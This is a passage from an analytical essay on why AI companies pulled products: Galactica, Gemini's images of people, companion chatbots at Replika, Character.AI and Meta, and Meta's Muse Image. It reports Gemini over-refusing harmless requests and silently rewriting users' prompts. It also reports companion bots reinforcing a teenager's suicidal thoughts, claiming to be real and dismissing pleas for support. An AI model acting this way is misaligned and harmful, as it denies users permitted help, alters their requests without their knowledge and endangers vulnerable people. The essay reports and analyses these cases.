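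Ross Taylor, who led the project, was more self-critical. "We should have known better," he wrote in a statement quoted by Willison (2023). He said that his team of eight had done the work of a team about ten times its size and, overstretched, had released a base model (one not further trained in how to respond to people) "without checks". The team had hoped to learn what scientists would ask and use their queries in later training. It had also assumed that people would accept the model's flaws because it came with four disclaimers about hallucination.

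Taylor gave more detail in Lambert's *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*. The team knew that the public might not be ready for such a demo, especially one from Meta, but wanted to move before larger rivals did. To get better prose, the team raised the model's "temperature", a setting that makes its choice of words more varied, and accidentally made its citations less accurate. Taylor considers the criticism overblown and says it reached a critical point. He also hinted that the true reasons for the closure would shock people, but said he wasn't sure he could discuss them.

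Public pressure could have mattered under all three accounts, but they support different versions of the sceptics' claim. If LeCun is right, a few exhausted researchers gave in to hostility, and Meta as a company made no decision. If Pineau is right, the critics persuaded Meta that people might be misled, which is a concern about harm. Taylor's hint leaves open the possibility of a reason that nobody has made public.

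The pressure also went beyond ridicule. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter that collected experts' reactions, found many underwhelmed and some "terrified". Greene posted his list of disturbing outputs on November 17, the day the demo closed, so it may have come too late to influence the decision. The jokes had started on the first day, but criticism like Black's was also circulating before the closure.

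### BlenderBot and ChatGPT

In August 2022, three months before Galactica, Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that sometimes gave incoherent, offensive or conspiratorial replies. Fortune (2023) describes a barrage of bad press. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) reports that Meta defended BlenderBot and left it up after it made racist comments, so embarrassment alone did not always make Meta retreat. Perhaps Galactica's errors mattered more because a scientific reference tool that invents references is of little use, whereas a chatbot that says something offensive can still hold a conversation.

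People more often compare Galactica with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30. Fast Company Middle East, for instance, says critics panned Galactica for spewing nonsense, "kind of like ChatGPT". LeCun says Galactica produced less false information than ChatGPT, and Pineau says it hallucinated less than other models. Both were defending their employer's work, and neither offered a side-by-side test. But ChatGPT plainly had the same kind of fault, so something else must explain why it stayed online.

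One possible explanation is how the companies presented their models. AI Weirdness argues that Galactica had the same flaws as other language models, and that the real problem was that Meta insisted it worked. People judged Galactica as a source of scientific knowledge, while ChatGPT's users could ask for a poem or a joke, where a false statement matters less.

Disclaimers explain less of why Galactica was withdrawn and ChatGPT was not, because both came with warnings. OpenAI's launch post said that ChatGPT could give plausible but wrong answers and that fixing this was "challenging". The difference may be that Meta's warnings on the Galactica website contradicted the promises above them.

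The models were also trained differently. OpenAI had used human ratings to train ChatGPT to respond helpfully to requests, while Galactica simply continued whatever text it received. Given a title about the benefits of eating glass, such a model tends to write the article that would follow. Lambert recalls that Galactica would write a poem about a sad goldfish only if the user formatted the request as a heading. Taylor doubts that training on human ratings would have saved a Meta model, though he thinks the chat interface was a large part of ChatGPT's success.

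Taylor's doubt comes from Meta's reputation, which was still damaged by the 2016 US election. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes a Google employee who thought people saw OpenAI as having "fewer sins to pay for" than the big technology companies. Ng makes the same point with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that the start-up Stability AI released with few safeguards and little criticism. He thinks it is reasonable to hold large companies to a higher standard because they can spread a new product so widely. But reputation can't be the whole explanation, since Meta did not withdraw BlenderBot.

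OpenAI had strong reasons to keep ChatGPT running. More than a million people used it in the first five days, and the company's whole business depended on language models. Many people tried Galactica as well, but Taylor says that language models were not a priority at Meta then, so the company lost little by closing the demo.

Galactica and ChatGPT differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference decided the outcome. The Galactica case also can't show whether Meta would have ignored serious harm that nobody laughed at. The demo closed before anyone could have measured its effect on science, and the jokes about land squids and worries about fake citations were reactions to the same model during the same two days.

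## Political controversy and a staged return: Google's Gemini images of people

Galactica's critics were mostly scientists and AI researchers, and Meta never reopened the demo. In February 2024, fifteen months after the demo closed, Google responded to a largely political dispute by stopping its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people. Google later restored the feature in stages, at first only for paying users.

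### From launch to suspension

Google added image generation to its chatbot, then called Bard, on February 1, 2024, according to Google's *Release Notes*. It renamed the chatbot Gemini a week later. On February 21, users of X started posting historically inaccurate pictures the chatbot had generated, as Morris reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (2024).

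An account called End Wokeness asked Gemini for a portrait of America's Founding Fathers. Tom's Hardware describes the result as showing a Native American man, an Asian man and two dark-skinned men. The Decoder's *Google's AI image generator overcompensates for racial bias, leading to historical inaccuracies* (2024) reports that a request for a German soldier in 1943 could produce images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-like uniforms.

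Gemini also refused some requests for images of white people. For example, Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reports that it would generate a glamour shot of a Chinese, Jewish or South African couple but not of a white one.

Google responded the same day in a statement quoted by Gizmodo. It said it was "generally a good thing" that Gemini generated a wide range of people, but admitted that Gemini was "missing the mark here". On Thursday morning Google suspended images of people and said an improved version would come "soon". The rest of the chatbot kept running. On Friday Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, apologised and explained what had gone wrong. Google's log of changes has no entry for the suspension.

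### Two faults, and how Gemini rewrote requests

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Somebody who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be one ethnicity. But the tuning made no exception for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Some of these are easy to recognise, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", because the user has named the ethnicity. A request for a German soldier in 1943 is harder because it doesn't mention race, and one needs some knowledge of history to rule out most of the range.

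The other fault, Raghavan wrote, was that the model had over time become far more cautious than Google intended and had refused harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive. He did not explain how this had happened.

Raghavan also wrote only of "tuning", without describing the mechanism. Other accounts agree that Gemini changed users' requests before an image was made. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* explains that the chatbot interpreted each request and passed its own version to Imagen 2, a separate model that made the image. According to the AI Incident Database, Gemini seemed to insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" into users' requests.

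Solana, in *Google's Culture of Fear*, gives the most detailed description, based on interviews with unnamed employees:

1. The chatbot recognised that a user wanted a picture and sent the request to a smaller language model.
2. The smaller model rewrote the request to make it more diverse. Google had trained it on examples written by yet another model, which worked from a diversity guide several pages long.
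3. The image model checked the new request against safety rules, generated the pictures and checked those too.

In Solana's example, a request for an auto mechanic became several requests, including one for a laughing Asian mechanic in overalls and one for an African American woman holding a wrench. Changing requests this way does no harm when the subject is a mechanic, but it produces historically inaccurate images when the subject is the Founding Fathers.

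Solana is openly hostile to Google's diversity policies, and his sources are anonymous. Still, his description fits what users saw and resembles a method OpenAI announced in 2022. Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it would vary the people in an image when a prompt such as "firefighter" specified neither race nor gender. OpenAI was trying to fix a real problem with its image generator, which usually drew chief executives as white men and drew Black men when users asked for an "angry man".

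Sources disagree more about why Google let the fault through. Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (2024) argues that it was a technical error by a company hurrying to catch up, and that nobody at Google set out to depict Vikings as Black. In *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (2024), Block and Reingold report that former employees instead blame a culture that put diversity ahead of excellence. Solana's sources say the Gemini team was warned before launch about "overdiversification", and one estimated that such work took half of the team's engineering hours.

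These explanations are compatible, since Google's priorities could explain both why it built such an elaborate rewriting system and why the warning had no effect. But Google's culture can't be the whole explanation. The Decoder reports that when the news site Axios tested Meta's image generator, Imagine, generic prompts also produced founding fathers and popes of colour.

### What made Google act

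Much of the pressure on Google was political. Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* reports that the criticism came particularly from the right, and that Elon Musk called Gemini's errors "racist and anti-civilizational". According to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*, the New York Post put the story on its cover and House Republicans reposted it with the caption "Joe Biden's America". Phan's *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* describes the suspension as part of a longer culture war over diversity programmes at technology companies.

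Google gave inaccuracy as its reason, and the pictures were inaccurate. As Platformer points out, a chatbot that draws 1930s German soldiers with no white men among them has made an obvious factual error. People with no interest in the culture war could object to that.

The timing suggests that publicity influenced Google's decision more than accuracy did. On Wednesday Google already knew the pictures were wrong, but it left the feature on and promised to improve it. By Thursday morning it had switched the feature off, although the pictures were no less accurate than the day before. The controversy had grown considerably in the meantime.

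Google withdrew Gemini's images of people but kept the text chatbot running, even though the political row soon spread to its written answers. One answer treated Musk's influence on society as comparable to Hitler's. A letter to Google published by the Office of Senator Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, complained that the company had made no public statement about these answers. Images of people were a three-week-old extra that Google could remove separately, whereas suspending written answers would have closed the whole product, for which Google had begun selling new business plans that same Wednesday.

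Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell after the suspension, so investors' reaction to the fall can't have caused it. On Monday, February 26, the shares dropped by as much as 4.4%, erasing more than $70 billion in market value, according to Bloomberg News' *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google's AI offerings*. Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* puts the loss since the suspension at 5.4%, or $96.9 billion. Share prices move for many reasons, so neither figure measures what the images cost Google. The analyst whom Bloomberg News quotes worried more broadly that people would come to see Google as an unreliable source of AI and turn to its competitors.

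The fall may have influenced what Google did next. On Tuesday evening Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told staff in a memo that some of Gemini's text and image responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable". He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, better launch processes and more testing. His tone was much harsher than that of Raghavan, who had apologised four days earlier for a feature that "missed the mark".

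Employees were unhappy too, though the evidence also comes from after the suspension. Solana's sources said that members of the Gemini team thought the real offence was depicting Black and Asian people as Nazis, rather than leaving white people out of history. If that is right, Google's staff and its conservative critics wanted the same pictures gone for almost opposite reasons.

Stratechery, a technology newsletter, accused Google of timidity and noted that technology companies have long been sensitive to accusations of bias. I find this persuasive because fear of being called racist would help explain both why Google added the diversity step and why it dropped the feature quickly when the accusation came from the other side.

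### Why a few weeks became six months

Demis Hassabis, head of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, said on February 26 that he hoped to restore the feature in the "next couple of weeks, few weeks", RTÉ reported. He seems to have thought the fault was simple. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *MWC 2024* (2024) quotes him describing a well-intended feature that Google had applied "too bluntly".

Other statements that week were less definite. In the text of his memo printed by Semafor, Pichai gave no date for a relaunch and wrote that Google would keep at it "for however long it takes", although MPR News' *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results 'offended our users'* (2024) reported that the memo pledged a relaunch in the coming weeks. Raghavan had promised "extensive testing" and significant improvements before Google turned the feature back on.

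Google announced the return on August 28, just over six months after the suspension, and did not explain the delay. One likely reason is that the problem was harder than Hassabis had suggested. Google could have stopped rewriting requests within days, but its image model would probably have gone back to drawing every chief executive as a white man. To fix the problem properly, Google needed a system that could determine from a few words whether a range of people was appropriate, and a mistake in either direction could start another scandal. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but would take "a lot of work", and that Google's team had probably lacked the resources or time to do it.

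Unlike OpenAI with GPT-4o, Google also had no reliable earlier version to restore. Gemini's feature for generating images of people had been public for only three weeks, and it apparently had the same fault throughout.

Google eventually brought the feature back on a new image model, Imagen 3, which it had unveiled in May. Waiting for Imagen 3 would explain much of the delay, although it isn't clear that Google needed a new image model to fix a fault in the step before it. Google also had little commercial reason to hurry, since Gemini was still useful without pictures of people and another failure would have been humiliating.

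### The return in stages

Google announced in *New in Gemini* that images of people would return over the following days as an "early access version" for paying individuals and businesses, starting in English. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) reported this as the feature's return, but most users had to wait longer.

| Date | Who could generate images of people in the Gemini app |
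|---|---|
| February 1, 2024 | Users writing in English |
| February 22, 2024 | Nobody |
| August 28, 2024 | Paying users in English, as early access (announced) |
| October 9, 2024 | Subscribers to Gemini Advanced, in English |
| October 21, 2024 | Business customers with a Gemini add-on, in English |
| Late February 2025 | Some free users as well |

The feature's return has two dates, August and October, because Google first announced early access and later logged a general release. Android Authority's *I tested Google's fancy image generator and quickly found its limits* (2024) describes the August launch as limited and confined to the US. In October, free users got Imagen 3 for subjects other than people, but Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini can finally make images again* notes that generating people still cost $19 a month.

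Google also brought images of people to its office software in stages. In January, Google (2025) added more languages to the image tool in Docs, Gmail and related programs but left out images of people. In February, Google (2025) made them available to business customers in these programs, but only in English. Later that month, Li found that the feature worked on some free Gemini accounts (*Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*). The suspension lasted six months for the first paying users and about a year for the first free ones.

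After the return, Gemini still would not make photorealistic images of identifiable people, images of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Most of these limits were old. Google had designed the original feature to avoid real people and violent or explicit images, and Solana's sources say its safety checks already blocked anything with children. An older version of Google's help page, probably from before the return, also excludes users under 18 and most of Europe. The feature therefore came back to far fewer users, but with few, if any, new limits on what they could ask for.

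### Whether Google fixed the fault

In *Imagen 3 vs. DALL-E 3*, a reviewer asked the new version for the Founding Fathers again and concluded that Google appeared to have solved the problem. This suggests that Google did more than restrict access, since the old prompts should otherwise still have produced the old mistakes for users who had access. The ban on identifiable people can't explain the result either, because Gemini did produce a picture.

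This is only one prompt, and a famous one that Google would certainly have tested. Google could also have passed it with a crude fix. Simply removing the diversity step would make the Founding Fathers look right, but the chief executives might all be white men again. A proper test would include both historical and open-ended prompts.

Google reported better evaluation sets, more red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and "significant progress" on images of people, but its announcement included no results. *Imagen 3*, the technical paper on the new model, describes how people rated its images for visual appeal and for how well they matched the prompt. Those ratings are of little use in assessing a fault that arose when other software changed the prompt before the image model received it. In February 2024, John Carmack, a well-known software developer, had argued that companies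 should publish the instructions they use to steer their models, which would have let outsiders check for themselves.

Some experts doubted that rewriting prompts could be enough, and Brookings (2024) left open whether it would work or developers would have to address the lack of diversity in their training data. Adobe had tried a different method, using the location in a user's profile to decide which ethnicities to show.

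Charging for access protected Google in one respect, because fewer people could look for new mistakes while it corrected the system. The paid release resembled the limited trial that Andrew Ng had wanted for Galactica, except that it came after a public failure. The restrictions were temporary, which suggests that Google grew confident in the repair.

By 2026 Gemini allowed more than it had at launch. It now makes images with the Nano Banana family of models, which The Next Web's *Google gives Gemini image generation that knows your life* describes as built on Gemini models and distinct from Imagen. Adults can upload photographs for editing and picture themselves with different hairstyles, according to Google's *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps*. Users under 18 still can't generate images on personal accounts, but Google has offered image generation to school accounts for all ages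 since December 2025 (Google, 2025).

With a user's permission, Gemini can also draw on their photo library to make pictures of family and friends, according to heise online's *Google Photos & Nano Banana 2*. PhotoWorkout's *Google Photos Now Makes AI Images From Your Library, Kids Included* (2026) objects that the other people in those photos have not given permission. In August 2024 Google had ruled out realistic images of identifiable people and images of children. Its policy now focuses more on how people use the images. The version that ConductAtlas' *Google Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) recorded in May bans content that sexualises minors or is meant to harass, bully or threaten particular people.

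## The claim that legal risk decides: companion chatbots

During a political row, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people without an order from any court or regulator. Makers of companion chatbots have faced far more legal pressure, so their withdrawals are a better test of whether legal risk determines whether companies withdraw models or features.

The argument starts from how companion apps earn money. People subscribe, or keep coming back, because a character seems to care about them, and the behaviour that alarms parents may be what customers want. Removing that behaviour cuts revenue at once, while users and their families bear most of the harm if it stays. A company therefore has reason to keep the feature until courts, regulators or legislators threaten to make it cost more than it earns.

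The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) made this argument about Character.AI, a platform where people create AI characters and talk to them. The company said it was ending open-ended conversation for under-18s because of concerns about safety and "emotional dependency". The firm pointed out that the change came after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, and suggested that legal risk was a more pragmatic motive.

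Timing alone is weak evidence that legal risk decides these cases, because lawsuits, press coverage and public anger tend to come at the same time. Comparing what the law required with what the company removed, and for which users, is more useful.

### Replika and the Italian order

Replika, made by the San Francisco company Luka, is a chatbot that users can set up as a friend, mentor or romantic partner. According to *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023), Replika had 2 million users, of whom 250,000 paid. For $69.99 a year, a user could make the chatbot a romantic partner and get extras such as voice calls. If every subscriber paid that price, Luka took in about $17.5 million a year.

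Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, told Tong that sexting and role-play were part of the business model, and that the company emphasized them more once it saw they could increase subscriptions. Eugenia Kuyda, the chief executive, disputed that Replika had lured users with promises of sex, but acknowledged that it had briefly run advertisements for "NSFW" (not safe for work) pictures.

On February 2, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the maker of Replika, to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. The order, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), cites recent press reports of tests that showed risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. The Garante also found that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and didn't block people who said they were underage. Luka had 20 days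 to report what it was doing about this, and faced fines and criminal penalties if it disobeyed.

Around the same time, Replika's chatbots began turning down sexual advances from users worldwide, with replies such as "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." The Italian order did not require this. It covered only personal data in Italy, where Luka complied by blocking the whole service, and it was based mainly on the missing age checks and an inadequate privacy policy.

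The Garante did not ask for an end to adults' erotic role-play later either. In June 2023 it suspended the order on six conditions, which Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) sets out:

- an updated privacy policy, shown to users before they register;
- an age gate on every registration page;
- a "cooling-off period", so that a child whom the gate rejects can't simply enter another date of birth;
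- an easy way for users to see, correct or delete their data;
- a plan for keeping out people under 18;
- a plan for letting users report inappropriate replies.

Kuyda told Tong that the removal had nothing to do with the Italian ban or with investors. She said she had felt the need to set safety and ethical standards proactively, and wanted to allow nothing beyond "PG-13 romance".

Luka's letters to the Garante make this harder to accept in full. On March 31, when the company asked the regulator to lift the order, it listed the limits on sexual conversation among its responses to the order. In June it promised that when the service reopened in Italy, users there would have only a free version and a paid "romantic" one, with no sexual conversations in either. So even if the order did not cause the removal, Luka soon used the removal as evidence of good behaviour.

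By the time of the March letter, Luka had already partly reversed the removal. Some users considered themselves married to their chatbots, and they protested loudly. Kuyda then let anyone who had signed up before February 1 switch back to the earlier version. Tong's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* quotes her promise to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". People who joined later would not get the option, and Luka planned a separate app for romance.

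The cut-off date is one day before the Italian order, which fits Kuyda's claim that the order was not the cause. But Luka didn't announce the date until March, so it can't show when the company made its decision.

The reversal is hard to explain with a simple version of the legal-risk claim, because the Italian order was still in force when Luka restored erotic role-play. A more careful version can explain it. Luka kept Italians out entirely, gave new users elsewhere a tamer product, and restored the old one for existing customers outside Italy. It would have lost those customers by keeping the restrictions, and no regulator had ordered it to refuse them.

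In April 2025, more than two years after the order, the Garante fined Luka for breaking data protection law and found that the company's age checks still had gaps. EDPB's *AI*, a summary from the board that coordinates Europe's data protection authorities, says that Luka had identified no legal basis for its data processing before February 2, 2023. Garante privacy's *AI*, a press release, puts the fine at €5 million and announces a new inquiry into how Luka trained its model. Luka has appealed. The fine is roughly a third of a year's subscription revenue at the 2023 price, so it would be a substantial loss, but the Garante imposed it for poor handling of data, not for erotic role-play as such.

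### Character.AI and the ban on teenagers' chats

Lawyers had a much clearer role in what happened at Character.AI. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024. According to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026), Setzer had a breakdown closely tied to a sexual and romantic relationship with one of the platform's characters. His family sued in October 2024, alleging that the chatbots exploited him emotionally and sexually, reinforced his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Several states then began investigating the company.

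Character.AI announced on October 29, 2025 that it would end "open-ended" chats for under-18s. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company already faced several suits accusing it of endangering children. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) also mentions growing pressure from lawmakers.

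The company phased in the ban, at first limiting teenagers to two hours of chat a day and then reducing the allowance until the ban took full effect on November 25. Windows Report's *Character.AI to End Open-Ended Chats for Teen Users by November 25* describes the planned replacements for chat, which were tools for making videos, stories and streams with the characters. A Character.AI spokesperson told KQED, a Californian broadcaster, that the company had consulted experts in teenagers' online safety and announced the change widely so that users had time to adjust. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* also reports a Berkeley bioethicist's fear that losing the chatbots could put some children at risk of self-harm.

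Character.AI's announcement that it would close the chats came a full year after the first suit over a death, so Morrison Foerster's phrase "shortly after a lawsuit" makes the sequence sound quicker than it was. If one wrongful-death suit were enough to make a company act, Character.AI should have closed the chats in 2024.

A build-up of lawsuits could explain the delay. In an invented example, each lawsuit has a 20% chance of costing the company $10 million, which is an expected loss of $2 million. A company that earned $5 million from teenagers' chats would keep the chats after the first suit but drop them by the third, when the expected loss would reach $6 million. Nobody outside the company knows the real numbers, and without them the theory can explain a delay of almost any length.

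The ban also depends on knowing who is under 18. Character.AI introduced its own "age assurance model", which estimates a user's age partly from the kinds of character they choose to talk to, according to techyes' *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. Such a system will presumably block some adults and admit some teenagers whose tastes are unusual for their age. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child safety advocates praised the ban, but also reports questions about the age checks.

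In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits over mental health crises and suicides, according to a headline in The American Bazaar. The settlements came after the ban, so they can't have prompted it, although the company may well have been negotiating by the time of the ban. They also leave open how a court would have judged the product, so families suing OpenAI over GPT-4o have no verdict to cite from these cases.

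### Whether the teenage ban will outlast the company

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes Character.AI's chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) lists the company's high costs first, then "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

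This confirms one part of the legal-risk argument, that lawsuits and investigations can be expensive enough to matter. But Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company said in its own bankruptcy papers that its business was unsustainable even without the legal costs. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million and reports that the company blamed high development costs.

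The bankruptcy also showed that the teenage ban has little legal force. Forty attorneys general told the court in October that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them. Two years of lawsuits and investigations had made the company change its product but had not produced a rule that would bind the next owner.

The states then fought Character.AI's plan to auction its platform together with the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*). Oregon's attorney general objected that nothing would stop a buyer from reselling the chats.

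At the December 1 auction, a newly formed company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the consumer app with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The investment firm Octave Advisors backs the buyer. 24matins' *Character.AI bradée après sa faillite* (2026) reports that the sale excludes minors' accounts and data, which partly addresses the states' objection.

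The exclusion doesn't settle whether the new owner must keep teenagers out of the chats. In the Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the chief executive says the buyer is committed to upholding the platform's safety standards. State regulators were still objecting before a court hearing later in December.

### Meta's pause on characters for teenagers

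Meta offers AI characters and a general AI assistant on its social apps. In August 2025 Reuters reported that some characters had held romantic conversations with underage users. eWeek's *Meta Rolls Out New AI Parental Controls* says this prompted Meta to overhaul its safety policies. The company promised its chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp would avoid sexual conversations with minors, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*.

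The nonprofit Common Sense Media judged Meta's AI companions unsafe for anyone under 18. Its report found that they misled teenagers by claiming to be real, and that Meta's system took part in planning dangerous activities but dismissed genuine requests for support.

Meta next promised parents more control. On October 17, 2025, Mosseri and Wang (2025) announced in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that parents would be able to block individual characters, turn off their children's one-on-one chats with all characters, and see which topics their children discussed. The tools were due early in 2026.

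Before they arrived, Meta announced on January 23, 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide in the coming weeks. The suspension covered anyone who had given a teenager's date of birth, as well as people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age prediction system classified as teenagers. Both groups could still use the AI assistant.

Meta said it paused teenagers' access because it was building a new version of the characters and wanted the parental controls to apply to that version. That is a sensible reason not to build controls for the old characters, but a poor reason to remove them before the new version was ready, especially since the pause did not apply to adults.

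Legal risk fills that gap fairly well. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026) notes that the announcement came a week before Meta was due to stand trial in Los Angeles over its apps' harms to children. A second trial, in a case brought by New Mexico, was due to start early in February. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026) reports that Meta's lawyers had tried to exclude testimony about chatbots from that case. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, and the Texas attorney general had also opened investigations into Meta and other companies.

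Meta may instead have paused the characters for teenagers because the parental controls it had promised for early 2026 weren't ready. Leaving the characters available without those controls would have looked bad even without a trial coming. The Los Angeles case was also about social media much more broadly, so pausing one AI feature could have helped Meta only a little there.

The pause has outlasted both trial dates. In August 2026, Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) announced a deal with 51 attorneys general on support for teenagers. In October, Meta added supervision tools to its separate Meta AI app that show parents the topics their children ask about but not the conversations, according to Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026). Teenagers do not appear to have regained access to the characters.

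### Timing and the rival explanations

The three companies responded at very different speeds.

| Withdrawal | From evidence of harm to legal step | From legal step to company's action |
|---|---|---|
| Replika's erotic role-play | Short: the Italian order of February 2, 2023 cites "recent" press tests | Days at most, though the order did not require it |
| Character.AI's chats for under-18s | Ten months at most, from a death in 2024 to the October 2024 suit | 12 months to the announcement, 13 to the full ban |
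| Meta's characters for teenagers | About five months, from the August 2025 report to the Los Angeles trial date | Announced one week before the trial date |

The wrongful-death suit concerned the gravest harm but produced the slowest response, which suggests that legal pressure alone did not set the pace. The response may have been slow because a company can argue a lawsuit for years, whereas a regulator's order takes effect at once and a trial date is fixed in advance.

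Press coverage is harder to separate from the law than any other possible cause. Journalists' tests of Replika led to the Garante's order, and the Reuters report on Meta came before both the company's policy changes and its pause. The news stories may have influenced the companies directly as well as through regulators. At Meta, the two pressures came some months apart. After the press report, Meta restricted what the characters could discuss with teenagers, and it paused access to them only when the trials were close. This timing is what the legal-risk view predicts, though it is a single case.

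Meta's first response, a change to its rules on romantic and sexual conversations, came after a news report. This also counts against the strongest form of the claim, since it shows that companies don't always wait for legal action before they give something up.

Users' complaints may also explain Replika's change. Hadero (2024) reports that the company toned down its characters after some users objected to unwanted advances. The Garante had noticed similar complaints in app-store reviews. But Luka could have satisfied those users by making sexual content optional, which is roughly what it did for existing customers in March. The complaints therefore better explain why Luka would want to change the product than why it first removed erotic role-play for everyone.

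App-store rules seem to have mattered less. Both main stores already listed Replika as suitable for people over 17, while Luka's own terms allowed children from 13 to use it with a parent's permission. In its letter of March 31, Luka told the Garante that 17+ was the highest rating Apple allowed and that existing users still had access to sexual conversations. If Apple's rules had forbidden these conversations outright, Luka probably wouldn't have restored them under the same listing.

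There is even less sign of pressure from payment firms. Luka kept selling subscriptions and proposed using customers' card details as an extra age check for the paid romantic version in Italy.

Investors are a more plausible influence, at least in 2023. One investor told Tong that many venture capital firms avoid "vice" businesses such as pornography because they fear for their reputation. She also reports that Character.AI had recently removed pornographic content and soon afterwards raised more than $200 million, according to a source. Character.AI replied that it had never supported such content. Investors' distaste for pornography would not explain the later bans on teenagers' chats, which also covered harmless conversations.

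The companies' safety concerns may well have been sincere. Character.AI ended all open-ended chat for minors, which went further than filtering sexual or suicidal content and fits the company's stated worry about emotional dependency. But adults can become dependent too. Replika's adult users described grief when their chatbots changed, yet neither Character.AI nor Meta withdrew its characters from adults.

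The difference may be whether the restricted users mainly posed a legal risk or brought in revenue. Minors held about a tenth of Character.AI's US accounts in November 2026, and they were at the centre of its most damaging lawsuits. Luka removed erotic role-play for adults who were paying for a romantic partner, then restored it for them within two months. Character.AI's restrictions on teenagers were still in place a year later, and Meta's were apparently still in place after more than ten months.

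## The claim that bargaining power decides: voices, faces and copyrighted characters

Sewell Setzer's family had been suing Character.AI for a year before the company announced that it would close its chats to teenagers. In May 2024, the actress Scarlett Johansson got a voice removed from ChatGPT in less than a week. Some people would call this contrast typical. They would argue that AI companies give way within days to film stars, estates, unions and studios because these groups can afford to sue, can refuse deals that the companies want, and can quickly get a complaint into the news.

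This view overlaps with the legal-risk argument, because the ability to sue is part of bargaining power. But if it is right, a famous person with a doubtful legal case should also get a quicker response than an unknown person with a good one. The Setzer and Johansson cases can't show whether this is true, because the companies had such different things to lose. ChatGPT kept four other voices, whereas Character.AI gave up an entire group of customers.

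### Muse Image and public Instagram accounts

On July 7, 2026, Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator inside its chatbot, Meta AI. A user could type the name of a public Instagram account, and Meta AI would use photos from that account to make a new picture. Meta suggested using the feature for things like party invitations. The feature excluded the accounts of under-18s but included every other public account unless its owner found the right setting and opted out. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026), Meta didn't notify people when somebody made an image of them, so a person who had never heard of the feature had little chance of finding out.

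Hollywood objected quickly. On Wednesday the talent agency CAA called on Meta to use people's likenesses only if they had opted in, according to TheWrap's *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*. On Thursday the actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members and all other Instagram users to opt out. Hannah Einbinder, an Emmy-winning actor, urged people on Instagram to do the same, Bueno Rebolledo and Dey report in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*.

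Meta at first defended the design. Tubefilter's *Meta’s latest feature uses Instagram content for AI fodder* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the tool had strong controls "from day one" and that adults could opt out with a couple of clicks. Alexandr Wang, who leads the lab that built Muse Image, told Axios that Meta was "being thoughtful" about what to do next. Meta added a note to its launch post, *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), at 3:45 p.m. Pacific time on Friday, about 77 hours after publishing the post. The note said that the feature had "missed the mark" and was no longer available.

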